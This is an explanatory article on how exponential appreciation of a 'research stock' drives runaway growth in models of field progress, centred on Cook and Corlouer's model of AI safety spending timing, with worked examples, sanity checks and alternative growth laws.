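# Exponential appreciation of research stocks in models of field progress

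## Research as a stock: the model and its terms

Some models that forecast a scientific field, or plan spending on it, represent everything the field has achieved as a single quantity, the research stock. Exponential appreciation is the assumption that this stock grows by a fixed percentage each year even if nobody pays for more research. The assumption makes little difference over a few years, but over several decades it can affect the results more than anything else in the model, including the spending decisions the model is meant to inform.

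The problem arises in planning for AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Its funders have to decide how fast to spend without knowing when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, will arrive. Cook and Corlouer (2022) modeled this decision in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* and used the model to argue that funders should spend faster than they were. They also noticed that exponential appreciation causes runaway research growth in their model, called this a "research explosion", and suggested several ways to avoid it.

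### Stocks, inflows and growth rates

In a savings account, the balance is a stock, an amount that exists at a given moment, and the deposits are an inflow, an amount added per year. If an account starts with $1,000, receives $100 a year and earns no interest, the balance reaches $2,000 after ten years, $4,000 after thirty and $6,000 after fifty.

Suppose instead that the owner deposits nothing and the bank pays 7 percent a year, with continuous compounding. The balance again reaches about $2,000 after ten years, so the two accounts look much alike for the first decade. After thirty years the second account holds about $8,200, and after fifty about $33,000. The difference comes from interest on earlier interest. Each year's increase is proportional to the balance, so the increases keep growing, a pattern called exponential growth. The doubling time is constant. It equals ln 2 (about 0.69)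 divided by the growth rate, or 9.9 years at 7 percent. If the rate is negative, the balance shrinks and the same formula gives a half-life, which is 23 years for a loss of 3 percent a year.

For a research stock R, the corresponding rate is the appreciation rate, λ. A positive λ means that the stock grows without any spending, and a negative λ means that it depreciates. The analogy is limited, though, because a bank can pay interest when someone else puts the money to work, while a modeller who gives research a positive λ still has to explain who produces the extra research and why they produce more of it when the stock is already large.

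### What the research stock contains

Cook and Corlouer define research as the AI safety community's ability to make AGI go well if the community had complete control over the system but could not delay its deployment forever. The stock includes technical knowledge, skilled safety researchers, and safe AI models that the community controls and could deploy. They measure it in "quality-adjusted relevant effort units", which they describe as semi-arbitrary. An expert's hour counts for more than a novice's, and work that is no longer useful does not count.

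The contents of this stock age differently. A proof stays true, although the systems it concerns may go out of use. A researcher can move to a new problem or leave the field. A safe model may be obsolete in a couple of years. A single value of λ averages over all of these, and that average changes if the mix changes.

A planner would want a single number for research mainly to compare a dollar spent this year with a dollar spent in ten years. The comparison requires calculating how much each dollar contributes to the research stock at the date AGI arrives. With one stock, this takes one equation. Separate stocks for knowledge, people and tools would each need their own growth rate, response to spending and weight in the final outcome, and the model already has around 40 free parameters.

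A single number also lets a planner set a target. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Safety knowledge is again one stock, but it is measured by the protection it gives, so that adding ln 2 to the stock halves the monthly hazard of catastrophe. In the paper's numerical scenario, the final AI system would carry about 57 times the hazard that the regulator allows if the company had no safety knowledge. The company therefore needs a stock of at least ln 57, or about 4.05, by the time it builds that system. Accumulating this stock takes 17.2 months at the fastest rate of learning in the scenario.

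This unit is easier to interpret than units of effort but no easier to observe. As Gan acknowledges, nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. The scenario's rate of learning instead comes from fitting the model to a forecasting group's judgments about risk.

Economists have a longer record of building such stocks from data. They usually use the perpetual inventory method, which subtracts a percentage of last year's stock for depreciation and adds this year's research. *Centrality in Production Networks and International Technology Diffusion* (2023) applies it to business spending on research and development, with depreciation of 15 percent a year. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) applies it to patent counts with the same baseline rate, and reports that using 10 percent instead made no significant difference to the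 results. At 15 percent, a stock without new research halves in a little over four years. These rates describe commercial knowledge, whose value may fade for reasons that do not apply to safety research, so they are more a reference point than an estimate. But both papers follow the convention that the stock depreciates and grows only through new research.

### From money to the probability of success

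The model of Cook and Corlouer has a single funder who controls all the money that the community has set aside for reducing risks from AI. In each year the funder chooses how much to spend on research, x_R, and how much on influence, x_I. Influence means control over how AGI gets built, whether through personal connections with developers or through legislation. Unspent money M earns interest at rate r:

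dM/dt = rM − x_R − x_I

The left side is the change in the funder's money per year. By default, the funder starts with $4 billion, and r falls from 20 percent a year towards 8.5 percent. The initial rate is high because it includes money from new donors as well as investment returns.

Spending on research adds to the research stock according to an equation explained in the next subsection. Spending on influence adds to a stock of influence, I, according to a similar equation with an extra factor for competition, because each dollar buys less influence as more groups try to sway AI developers. Under the model's default settings, a dollar bought 60 percent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and it eventually buys 2 percent as much.

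The two stocks then combine into preparedness, S:

S = (γR^ρ + (1−γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight on research and ρ describes how well one stock can substitute for the other. At ρ = 1 the stocks are perfect substitutes, and preparedness is a weighted sum of the two. As ρ falls, the scarcer stock becomes more of a bottleneck. The default ρ is 0.3 because Cook, who chose the values, thought the problem was mainly technical but impossible to solve in practice without influencing developers.

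An S-shaped curve turns preparedness into Q, the probability that AGI goes well if it arrives at that moment:

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S−S₀)))

The probability of success is one half when S equals S₀. The constant l sets the curve's steepness. Extra preparedness helps most near the middle of the curve and very little at either end, where success is nearly certain or very unlikely. Users set the curve by choosing its steepness and the chance of success if AGI arrived this year. In the main results, Cook and Corlouer set that chance at 25 percent for an easy problem, 10 percent for a medium one and 4 percent for a hard one, with a flatter curve for harder problems.

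Since nobody knows when AGI will arrive, the last step averages over the AGI timeline, a probability distribution p(t) over arrival dates:

U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−dt) dt

For each possible date, the integrand multiplies the probability of success at that date by the probability that AGI arrives then. The factor e^(−dt) discounts for other catastrophes that might make the work useless before then. At the default d of 2 percent a year, success in 2100 counts 21 percent as much as success in 2022. The funder seeks the spending schedule that maximizes U.

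Under this structure, the growth law for research matters more to users with longer timelines. A user who puts most of the probability on the next ten years needs to estimate the research stock R only over that period, while a user with a median of 2050 needs to estimate it several decades out, so a small error in the yearly growth rate has longer to compound.

### The research equation, term by term

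The research stock follows this equation, where x is now spending on research alone:

dR/dt = x^η R^α + λR

The left side is the change in the stock per year. The product x^η R^α is the inflow, the new research that the funder's money buys. The term λR is appreciation or depreciation, which occurs whether or not the funder spends anything.

The stock appears twice on the right side of the equation. In the inflow, existing research changes how much new research a dollar buys. If spending stops, x^η is zero, so the inflow is zero however large the stock is. In the term λR, the stock grows or shrinks without any spending.

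The table gives the default values for both stocks, with 90 percent confidence ranges.

| Parameter | Research | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Spending exponent, η | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.6) | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.5) |
| Stock effect on spending, α | 0 (−1.5 to 1) | 0.3 (−0.75 to 1) |
| Appreciation rate, λ | −0.03 (−0.2 to −0.01) | −0.25 (−3 to −0.15) |

The paper presents these values as Cook's guesses, which Corlouer does not fully endorse. Cook thought about each for at least five minutes, and sometimes no longer. The width of the ranges is at least as informative as the defaults.

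The **spending exponent, η,** sets how strongly the inflow responds to spending. Doubling the budget would double the inflow at η = 1, but at the default of 0.3 it multiplies the inflow by only 2^0.3, or about 1.23. At that default, the best fifth of the spending produces about 60 percent of the new research. Cook and Corlouer suggest that citation counts or votes on specialist forum posts could provide a better estimate of η, but they did not make one.

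**The stock effect on spending, α.** A positive α makes new research cheaper as the stock grows. At α = 0.5, a fourfold increase in the stock doubles what a given budget buys. This could happen if earlier work splits a hard problem into pieces that many people can tackle at once, or if an established field attracts stronger researchers. A negative α makes new research more expensive as the stock grows. This could happen if newcomers have more to read before they can contribute, or if progress comes to depend on a few problems that only a few people can solve. Cook was unsure which effects are stronger, and so chose α = 0. R^α then equals 1, and past research doesn't affect the price of new research.

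**The appreciation rate, λ,** is negative by default because research can lose relevance as the methods for building AI change, and people can lose or forget it. Cook and Corlouer guess that between 1 and 30 percent of the research on today's language models would still be useful if AGI took until mid-century. Over the 38 years in their calculation, keeping 30 percent means a λ of ln(0.3)/38, or about −0.03, and keeping 1 percent means a λ of about −0.12. The default is therefore at the slow end of their guess, with a half-life of about 23 years. The economists' 15 percent a year is inside the 90 percent range, near the fast end.

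With all three defaults in place, the equation becomes

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R

and it behaves tamely. If spending is constant, the stock rises until yearly depreciation equals the yearly inflow, which happens when the stock is about 33 times the inflow. It then stays there. Doubling the budget permanently raises that ceiling by 23 percent.

In the model's historical inputs, spending on safety research totals $198 million since 2005 and grows by 25 percent a year, which implies a rate of roughly $45 million a year by 2022. With money in millions of dollars, the default equation gives a stock of about 26 units in 2022, an inflow of about 3.1 units a year, and depreciation of about 0.8 units a year. Depreciation at the default λ therefore slowed the growth of the young field's stock only modestly, but it would matter much more to a funder who saved for decades and let the stock run down.

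Research may not decay with the calendar at all. In a variant of the risk-ceiling model, Gan makes safety knowledge lose value as AI capability rises, so that only half of what a company learned at the start survives to the end. If capability stands still, nothing decays. Whether decay depends on time or capability could matter when AGI is far off. A calendar-based λ will overstate how much of today's research has gone stale if AGI comes late because progress is slow. But if the delay comes from the field having to abandon today's methods, even 3 percent a year may be too low.

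### Outside research and the research explosion

Research does not explode in the default model, but it can when a user tries to account for research that the funder does not pay for, such as work in universities. The equation has no term for this outside research. Cook and Corlouer suggested approximating it with a positive λ, but called the approximation poor. It changes what R means, since the stock must now include outsiders' work, and it assumes that outsiders produce research in direct proportion to the existing stock. More research then brings more outside research, which enlarges the stock again, and so research explodes.

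Free growth can also be linear. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes that half of a company's usual safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, because the company learns from studying the systems it has already deployed. Like regular deposits into an account, this half adds to the stock at a steady monthly rate, whatever the stock's size, so it does not compound. The baseline version of the model has neither appreciation nor depreciation.

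Cook and Corlouer sketched their own alternatives without building them:

- Replace λR with λR^β, where β lies between 0 and 1, so that appreciation slows relative to the stock as the stock grows.
- Raise the discount rate d to cover the chance that somebody else solves the problem first, although this unrealistically has the other group's success come as a surprise.
- Add a separate term y(t) to the research equation for the research that outsiders produce each year.
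- Start again with a different kind of model, in which the funder's spending only speeds up progress that would have happened anyway.

The omission of outside research is one of several simplifications the authors listed. In the model, the AGI timeline does not respond to the funder's actions, even though influence might delay AGI. Progress in AI does not speed up safety research, and safety spending does not draw attention to AI. The exponents stay fixed for the whole century, although the authors thought returns to spending were changing as funders found more projects worth supporting. The numerical method can also miss the best schedule. The authors expected the first two of these to have little effect on the results, though they had a reservation about delay when timelines are long.

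They were more worried about outside research, which they expected to be the model's biggest weakness, "especially for those with long AGI timelines". They reasoned that if outsiders do very little, the model can ignore them, and if outsiders do a great deal, the funder's own schedule hardly matters. They added that a funder's real task might be to move the world from having very little outside research to having a great deal.

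With a positive λ, outside research is proportional to the stock, so every unit the funder buys causes outsiders to produce more, and their additional work causes more again. Funding a field may well recruit people who never take the funder's money, but this is a strong causal claim. A user who raises λ only to account for the existence of university research makes that claim unintentionally.

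## Checking what exponential appreciation does to a model

The simplest way to see how much a positive λ adds is to set α to 0 and hold spending constant, so that the funder buys the same amount of research every year. If s stands for that yearly inflow, x^η, the research equation becomes

dR/dt = s + λR

To solve it, let Z = R + s/λ. Z differs from R only by a constant, so the two change at the same speed, and s + λR equals λZ. Z therefore grows exponentially from its starting value, and substituting R back in gives

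R(t) = (R₀ + s/λ)e^(λt) − s/λ

where R₀ is the starting stock. At λ = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but in that case the stock just gains s a year, and R(t) = R₀ + st.

The table follows a field that starts with 100 units of research and whose funder buys 5 more each year.

| Appreciation rate, λ | Stock after 5 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | 109 | 135 | 152 |
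| 0 | 125 | 225 | 350 |
| 0.05 | 157 | 598 | 2,336 |
| 0.1 | 197 | 1,777 | 22,212 |
| 0.2 | 315 | 18,527 | 2,753,283 |

After five years the largest stock is less than three times the smallest. After 25 years it is 137 times as large, and after 50 years about 18,000 times.

Over short periods e^(λt) is close to 1 + λt, so exponential growth is hard to tell from linear growth. At λ = 0.1, appreciation adds 10 units a year at the start. If outsiders instead contributed 10 units every year, however large the stock became, the stock would reach 175 after five years, 475 after 25 and 850 after 50. Compounding raises the five-year figure by only 13 percent, but it nearly quadruples the 25-year figure and multiplies the 50-year figure by 26. A planner looking five years ahead still needs a reasonable estimate of the initial 10 units a year, but can mostly ignore whether appreciation compounds. As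 a rough guide, compounding starts to matter when λt approaches 1, which takes ten years at λ = 0.1 and twenty at λ = 0.05.

### What the term assumes

At λ = 0.1, the field has 1,777 units after 25 years. It started with 100, and the funder bought 125. The other 1,552, or 87 percent of the total, come from appreciation, and nobody in the model works on them. If the funder had never spent anything, the field would still have 1,218 units.

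The term also assumes that every past unit keeps producing at the same rate forever. A result from the first year yields a tenth of a unit in the second year and another tenth in the fiftieth, and everything it yields in between goes on producing at the same rate. This assumes that follow-up questions never run out and that no two results lead to the same one.

Depreciation at a constant rate is much easier to defend than appreciation, although the term is the same with the opposite sign. It assumes that each unit has the same chance of going out of use in any given year. That is crude, but a result can go stale without anyone doing anything, however many other results the field has. The stock grows only when someone does the work. Economic models often reflect this difference. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), 2 percent of the knowledge stock becomes obsolete each period,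 and only research replaces it. In the baseline simulation, research at first adds too little to make up the loss, so the stock shrinks for five periods before it starts to grow. A single λ that combines both processes would hide how much growth the model assumes without any work. If the net rate is 10 percent and obsolescence is 2 percent, that growth is 12 percent.

What a planner mostly wants from λ is a way to compare research at different dates. The **carry-forward multiplier** is the number of units of research at a later date that result from one extra unit today. When α is 0, it is the factor that multiplies R₀ in the solution above:

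carry-forward multiplier = e^(λT)

Here T is the number of years between the two dates. At λ = 0.1 the multiplier is 12.2 over 25 years and 148 over 50. At λ = −0.03 it is 0.47 and 0.22. So a planner who expects to need the research in 25 years would value a unit bought today at about twelve units bought at the end if λ is 0.1, but at less than half a unit if λ is −0.03. Small errors in λ also matter, since raising it by two percentage points raises the multiplier by 65 percent over 25 years and by 172 percent over 50.

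### Growth that needs spending

Existing research can also speed up new research through α, the stock effect on spending. This is easy to confuse with appreciation because a larger stock can lead to faster growth in both cases. However, growth through α stops when spending stops.

With constant spending, no appreciation and any α other than 1, the solution is

R(t) = (R₀^(1−α) + (1−α)st)^(1/(1−α))

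In *When economic growth is less than exponential*, Groth, Koch and Steger (2010) derive a formula of this form for the knowledge that a constant-size research workforce produces. The next table applies it to a field that again starts with 100 units, with spending set in each case so that the inflow starts at 5 units a year.

| Stock effect on spending, α | Stock after 5 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
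|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 225 | 350 |
| 0.5 | 127 | 264 | 506 |
| 1 | 128 | 349 | 1,218 |
| 1.5 | 131 | 711 | infinite from year 40 |

When α is below 1, the stock grows more slowly than exponentially. At α = 0.5, the growth rate falls from 5 percent a year to 3.1 percent after 25 years and 2.2 percent after 50, but the stock still grows without limit. Groth and colleagues point out that there is a whole range of possibilities between stagnation and exponential growth, though economists often treat anything short of exponential growth as stagnation.

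At α = 1 growth is exponential, at a rate that depends on the budget.

If α is above 1, the stock becomes infinite after 1/((α−1)g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. At α = 1.5 and 5 percent growth, this takes 40 years. The economist Robert Solow worked out the equivalent result for physical capital in *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994). He supposed that output rises slightly more than in proportion to capital, so that 20 percent more capital yields a bit more than 21 percent more output. Data might never reveal so small a departure from proportionality, yet a country that invests a tenth of its output, with capital worth about one year's output, would reach infinite output in about 200 years. If returns instead diminish even slightly, accumulation alone cannot sustain exponential growth permanently. Solow considered it wholly implausible that returns would be exactly proportional.

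The same objection applies to λR, in which the stock has an exponent of exactly 1. A slightly smaller exponent gives a growth rate that falls over time, and a slightly larger one gives an infinite stock at a finite date. Exponential appreciation is the boundary between these two very different kinds of behavior, though its familiarity can make it look like a moderate assumption. Cook and Corlouer's 90 percent range for α also ends exactly at this boundary.

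These results assume constant spending. If the budget grows exponentially, the stock can grow exponentially even when α is below 1 and λ is zero. With η at 0.3 and α at 0, a budget that rises by 25 percent a year eventually makes the stock grow by about 7 percent a year. A modeler who sees a field growing steadily should therefore check its funding before concluding that its research appreciates.

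The choice between α and λ also changes the value of early research. Without appreciation, the carry-forward multiplier under constant spending is (R(T)/R₀)^α. Over 25 years in the examples above, it is 1.6 at α = 0.5 and 3.5 at α = 1, compared with 12.2 for appreciation at 10 percent.

### Five checks

Modelers in other fields have standard ways of finding this kind of problem. In *Model laboratories* (2020), a guide for ecologists, Turner recommends pushing inputs to extremes, varying the parameters widely and asking whether changing the model's boundary would change the advice drawn from it. Turner also warns against relying on a good fit to past data, because several models can fit the same history equally well but respond very differently to a small change.

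The tests vary widely in how long they take. In *The Case for Thoroughly Testing Complex System Dynamics Models*, Wakeland and Hoarfrost (2005) ran a standard set of twelve on a published model of pressure inside the skull after a brain injury. Sensitivity analysis took 37 hours and led to no changes in the model. Extreme-condition tests took nine hours and were rated more useful. Checking the units took one hour and revealed missing conversion factors, as well as scaling factors with no real-world meaning. The usefulness ratings are subjective and come from a single model, but they suggest starting with the quick tests.

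For a research stock, five checks cover most of what can go wrong.

| Check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Set all spending to zero | The stock stays level or shrinks, or grows only through work the modeler has described | The stock keeps growing at rate λ |
| Change λ by a few percentage points | The numbers move but the advice stays the same | The advice reverses, or a stock that leveled off now runs away |
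| Double the time horizon | The second half adds about as much research as the first, unless spending rises | The second half dwarfs the first |
| Change the unit of R | All results are the same after conversion | The advice or the funder's share of the research changes |
| Ask who does the added work | The modeler can name the people and who pays them | The work needs more people or money than anyone could supply |

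Turner's example is a model of a river that supplies farms and a wildlife refuge. When the river's flow is set to zero, the refuge's plants are gone by month 30 and its animals by about month 36, as one would expect. At λ = 0.1, the research stock in the first table fails the equivalent test of zero spending, because 69 percent of its 25-year total remains when the only funder disappears.

A check should cover the research stock as well as the model's final output, because the output looks reasonable even when the stock is enormous. Cook and Corlouer convert preparedness into a probability, which cannot exceed 1. At their default substitutability, ρ = 0.3, a large enough research stock makes success nearly certain with no influence at all. This contradicts Cook's reason for choosing 0.3, that influence is indispensable in practice.

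Changing an input changes the numbers in any model. When varying λ, the results to look for are the two that Turner distinguishes from this numerical sensitivity: a change in the pattern of behavior and a reversal of the recommended policy. The example stock approaches a ceiling of 167 units at λ = −0.03, but at λ = 0.03 it has no ceiling and reaches 1,028 units after 50 years. Cook and Corlouer's 90 percent range for λ is entirely negative, so a user who tests only values within it will never see the ceiling disappear. Turner suggests testing about twice the range that seems plausible and varying several parameters together.

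Testing values on both sides of the default is also worthwhile, because a user who tries only one direction could easily guess wrong about the other. When Cook and Corlouer changed α from 0 to either −0.5 or 0.5, the recommended spending rate rose in both cases. They had expected the increase less for the negative value and left the explanation for later work.

One check is to run the model over a longer horizon, since doubling the horizon squares the carry-forward multiplier. At λ = 0.1, with constant spending, the example stock gains 1,677 units in its first 25 years and 20,435 in the next 25. At λ = 0 it gains 125 units in each period. This check matters for Cook and Corlouer because they compute spending schedules out to 2100. Between 2022 and 2100, the multiplier is 49 at λ = 0.05 and about 2,400 at λ = 0.1.

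Suppose the modeler measures research in tenths of the old unit. The starting stock becomes 1,000 and the yearly inflow becomes 50. At λ = 0.1, the stock after 25 years is 17,774 tenths, the same amount as before. If the modeler converts the starting stock but forgets the inflow, the result is 12,742, and the part that comes from the funder's spending falls from 31 percent to 4 percent. The mistake is easy to make because x^η contains no visible conversion factor between dollars and research. Cook and Corlouer avoid it by calculating the starting stock from past spending with the same equation. Their success curve still depends on the unit because its steepness l is measured per unit of preparedness, so anyone who rescales the stocks must also rescale l.

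The appreciation rate passes this check because 10 percent a year is the same rate in any unit of research. λR is therefore convenient for modelers who have no natural unit for research, but this convenience is not evidence that research appreciates exponentially.

After 25 years at λ = 0.1, appreciation adds 178 units a year, while the funder still buys 5. If it takes 50 researchers to produce the funder's 5 units, it would take about 1,800 equally productive outside researchers to produce the other 178.

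The cost is harder to believe. With η at its default of 0.3 and spending measured in millions of dollars, an inflow of 5 units costs $214 million a year. Buying 178 units a year at the same returns would cost about $32 trillion, roughly the annual output of the United States. At λ = 0.05 the equivalent figure is $83 billion. These figures probably overstate the real cost, because one funder runs out of good projects faster than thousands of universities and companies would. Even so, anyone who keeps λ at 0.1 has to explain how outsiders can do this work for so much less than the funder would have to pay.

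### The case for keeping the term

Fields sometimes grow without help from their main funder, so deleting λ could leave out real growth. Toby Ord, a philosopher writing for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, argued that recruiting people to reduce existential risk could produce double-digit annual growth for a while. He wrote that an extra hour of recruiting early on could "very well" lead to a hundred extra hours of work later. Ord thought most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. If the hundredfold return is treated as a carry-forward multiplier over that period, it implies a λ of 13 to 18 percent.

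But Ord was describing people, and he valued early research much less. He thought specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later, because it could address the wrong risk or duplicate what others would have done anyway. He made an exception for early research that helped in some other way, such as by giving the subject enough academic credibility to attract mainstream researchers.

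In an appendix, Cook and Corlouer describe a second model with a similar division. One stock contains "things that grow", such as skills, people, trust and some kinds of knowledge. It grows by 40 percent a year at first, and the rate later falls to 20 percent. The funder can draw on this stock to produce direct work, such as applying safety ideas to current AI systems. Direct work loses value at a rate of 50 percent a year. In their main model, researchers and findings share one stock, so when λ is positive, old findings grow in value at the same rate as the research community.

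**Trained people train others.** This is the most direct argument for proportional growth, since twice as many supervisors can take on twice as many students. It supports a positive growth rate for the number of researchers as long as there are enough students and jobs, and enough funding to pay both supervisors and students.

Sempere's draft paper *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (2020) includes these costs. Recruitment takes both money and members' time, and in the simulations the movement loses 5 percent of its members a year. Sempere assumes that a team of five can recruit about five people a year on a budget of $20,000. If this worked equally well at any scale, and every recruit became a recruiter, membership would double every year. Sempere notes that the best strategy in such cases can be a recruiting loop that "takes over the world", and so adds diminishing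 returns. In the simulations, multiplying both recruiters and budget by a hundred brings in less than eight times as many people. Membership still grows exponentially in the long run, at about 3 percent a year, but this growth comes from assumed outside trends in members' incomes and the ease of recruiting.

A proof can suggest further theorems, and a new tool can make new experiments possible. Results can also be combined, and doubling their number from 100 to 200 raises the number of possible pairs from 4,950 to 19,900. This doesn't guarantee faster than exponential growth, because somebody has to work out which combinations are useful. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) therefore adds the costs of generating and checking ideas to a model of knowledge growth. With the amount of research labor fixed, growth stalls if these costs rise faster than the flow of ideas,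 and explodes in finite time if the flow of ideas rises faster than the costs. Growth stays constant only if the two balance exactly.

New questions are therefore a reason to raise α, since they make each researcher more productive without adding researchers. AI systems that do research could weaken the distinction between questions and people to answer them, but they need computing power, which also costs money.

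**A visible field attracts entrants.** This effect also belongs under α when the funder pays the entrants. But some entrants bring their own funding. A professor who reads about AI safety and moves an existing laboratory into the field adds research that the original funder didn't pay for. Self-funded entry is the best reason for a positive λ, because it explains both who does the extra research and why a larger field would get more of it.

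It does not justify a permanent growth rate. Some of those professors would have come anyway, and their work belongs in a separate term for outside research. The number of people who might come is also limited, and Ord expected exponential growth to level off once the movement had reached those who were easiest to reach or already interested. If growth will have levelled off for most of the period, Ord suggested, it may be better to treat it as a one-time improvement, like an organization learning to raise $1 million a year instead of $10,000.

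A modeler who wants to keep the exponential term can estimate when the field would run out of recruits. A field of 100 researchers that could eventually attract 10,000 would run out after 46 years if it grew at 10 percent a year, or after 23 years at 20 percent. Its growth would presumably slow well before then.

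## Choosing a slower growth law for the stock

A research field that grows without help from its main funder will probably slow down eventually, so a modeler who keeps some appreciation in the model has to decide what slows it. Growth could slow as the stock gets larger, as it nears a maximum, or as time passes, and each of these leads to a different equation.

In the table below, every field starts with 100 units of research and at first gains 10 units a year. The funder spends nothing. The last column gives the carry-forward multiplier for a unit added today.

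| Growth law | Stock after 5 years | After 25 years | After 50 years | Multiplier over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, λ = 0.1 | 165 | 1,218 | 14,841 | 12.2 |
| Power law, β = 0.5 | 156 | 506 | 1,225 | 2.25 |
| Ceiling at 400 | 157 | 361 | 398 | 0.47 |
| Rate fading from 10 percent to zero | 148 | 250 | 270 | 2.50 |
| Rate fading from 10 percent to −3 percent | 144 | 156 | 81 | 1.56 |

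After five years the stocks differ by less than 15 percent. After 25 years the exponential stock is more than twice as large as any of the others, and its multiplier is almost five times the next largest.

When growth depends only on the size of the stock, the multiplier is the field's yearly gain in 25 years divided by its yearly gain today. The field gains 10 units a year at first, so one extra unit today puts it a tenth of a year ahead of schedule. It stays a tenth of a year ahead without further spending, and in 25 years that lead is worth a tenth of the yearly gain at that time. Under exponential growth the yearly gain rises from 10 units to 122, so the multiplier is 12.2. A slower growth law lowers the multiplier because the same lead is worth fewer units when the field is gaining less each year.

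### A smaller exponent

The remedy that Cook and Corlouer suggested for the research explosion was to raise the stock to a power in the appreciation term:

dR/dt = λR^β

The appreciation exponent, β, sets how strongly outside research responds to the size of the field. At β = 0.5, a field four times as large attracts twice as much outside research. At β = 1 the response is proportional, and growth is exponential. At β = 0 the field gains the same amount every year, whatever its size.

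Dividing both sides by R^β and integrating gives a formula for the stock. If g₀ stands for the initial growth rate, here 10 percent a year, the formula is

R(t) = R₀[1 + (1−β)g₀t]^(1/(1−β))

This formula has the same form as the one for growth through α under constant spending, but here the stock keeps growing when spending stops. At β = 1 this formula divides by zero, so a program needs to use the exponential instead.

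For β = 0.5 the example simplifies to R = (10 + t/2)². The yearly gain rises from 10 units to 22.5 after 25 years and 35 after 50, while the growth rate falls from 10 percent to 4.4 percent and then 2.9 percent. The first doubling takes 8.3 years, the second 11.7 and the third 16.6. Groth and colleagues describe the pattern with a single rule, which is that the growth rate's percentage rate of decline is proportional to the growth rate itself. At β = 0.5, a growth rate of 10 percent a year is falling by 5 percent of its value a year, and a growth rate of 4 percent is falling by 2 percent of its value.

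The results depend heavily on β, especially near 1.

| Appreciation exponent, β | Stock after 5 years | After 25 years | After 50 years | Multiplier over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 350 | 600 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 156 | 506 | 1,225 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 160 | 697 | 2,563 | 4.3 |
| 0.9 | 163 | 931 | 5,767 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 165 | 1,218 | 14,841 | 12.2 |
| 1.1 | 167 | 1,776 | 102,400 | 23.7 |

As with α, an exponent above 1 makes the stock infinite in a finite time, 1/((β−1)g₀) years. With g₀ = 0.1, this takes 100 years at β = 1.1 and 20 years at β = 1.5. *Power law behaviour in the saturation regime of fatality curves*, which uses the same equation for deaths from COVID-19, rules out exponents above 1 for this reason. A modeler who draws β at random to represent uncertainty should also exclude values above 1, because a few such draws could dominate the average.

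If the funder spends nothing, the multiplier between dates t and T is (R(T)/R(t))^β for any β. Unlike under exponential growth, the multiplier over a 25-year period depends on when the period begins. At β = 0.5 it is 2.25 over the first 25 years but only 1.56 over the next 25, because the field is larger by then and its proportional growth is slower. The funder's own spending also lowers the multiplier. If the funder buys 5 units a year, the stock reaches 684 after 25 years and the multiplier for a unit bought at the start falls to 2.08. The 125 purchased units add 178 to the stock, compared with 559 under exponential appreciation.

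There is some evidence that ideas grow more slowly than the volume of research. *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (2015) proposed measuring a field's conceptual territory by counting the different phrases in the titles of batches of several thousand articles. *Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) applied a version of this method to an archive of computational linguistics papers. The number of papers grew exponentially, but the number of distinct scientific terms per batch grew more slowly. If outside effort rises in proportion to the number of papers, this supports a β below 1. It doesn't show how far below, because a count of terms in a fixed number of titles measures how varied the work is at one time, while a research stock accumulates over many years.

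Epidemiologists have more experience with this equation, using cases in place of research. Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, simulated outbreaks with true exponents between 0.9 and 0.96. They fitted an exponential curve to the first 15 days and used it to forecast the next 15. Even at 0.96, the forecasts quickly diverged from the simulated outbreaks. But their outbreaks initially grew at 40 percent a day, and 30 days at that rate is comparable to 120 years at 10 percent a year. In the research example, an exponent of 0.96 makes the stock 11 percent smaller than exponential growth would after 25 years, and 36 percent smaller after 50.

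Their survey of real outbreaks found exponents that averaged about 0.6 for Ebola in the districts of West Africa, but ranged from about 0.1 in two districts to nearly 1 in others. If the same disease can spread so differently in neighboring districts, an exponent borrowed from physics or medicine is weak evidence about AI safety. A later section covers direct estimates for the production of ideas. Without them, it seems sensible to run a model at several values between 0 and 0.9 and see whether the advice changes.

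The power law suits a modeler who believes that a larger field attracts more outside research, but with diminishing returns. Its main weakness is that the stock still grows without limit when nobody spends anything, so the modeler has to say who does the work. The amount of work required is easier to believe than under exponential growth. After 50 years at β = 0.5, annual outside work must be 3.5 times its starting level, compared with 148 times under exponential growth.

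### The unit trap

Changing β also changes the meaning of λ, so trying to correct one error this way can easily introduce a large new one. In the term λR^β, λ is a percentage per year only when β is 1, which reduces the term to λR.

If a modeler changes β from 1 to 0.5 but keeps λ at 0.1, a stock of 100 units gains only 0.1 × 100^0.5 = 1 unit in the first year, when it should still gain 10. The field starts growing at 1 percent a year and reaches 127 units after 25 years instead of 506. The modeler might conclude that a smaller exponent nearly eliminates appreciation, when most of the drop comes from the accidental cut in the starting rate.

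The size of the error depends on the unit of research. If the modeler counts in tenths of a unit, the starting stock is 1,000 and the first inflow is 3.2 tenths, or about a third of an original unit. In Cook and Corlouer's model, even the unit of money matters, because the model calculates the starting stock from past spending. With their default settings, the stock in 2022 is about 1,640 if spending is in dollars, 26 if it is in millions and 3.3 if it is in billions. With λ = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the stock for the same field would appreciate at 0.25 percent, 2 percent or 5.5 percent a year, depending on which of these units the modeler uses.

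When the stock is below 1, lowering β speeds up growth instead of slowing it. A stock of 0.25, for example, grows twice as fast at β = 0.5 as at β = 1, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. If a modeler measures research in large units, the stock may start below 1, and a lower β would then make it grow faster until it reaches 1.

The solution is to choose the initial growth rate first and calculate λ from it:

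λ = g₀R₀^(1−β)

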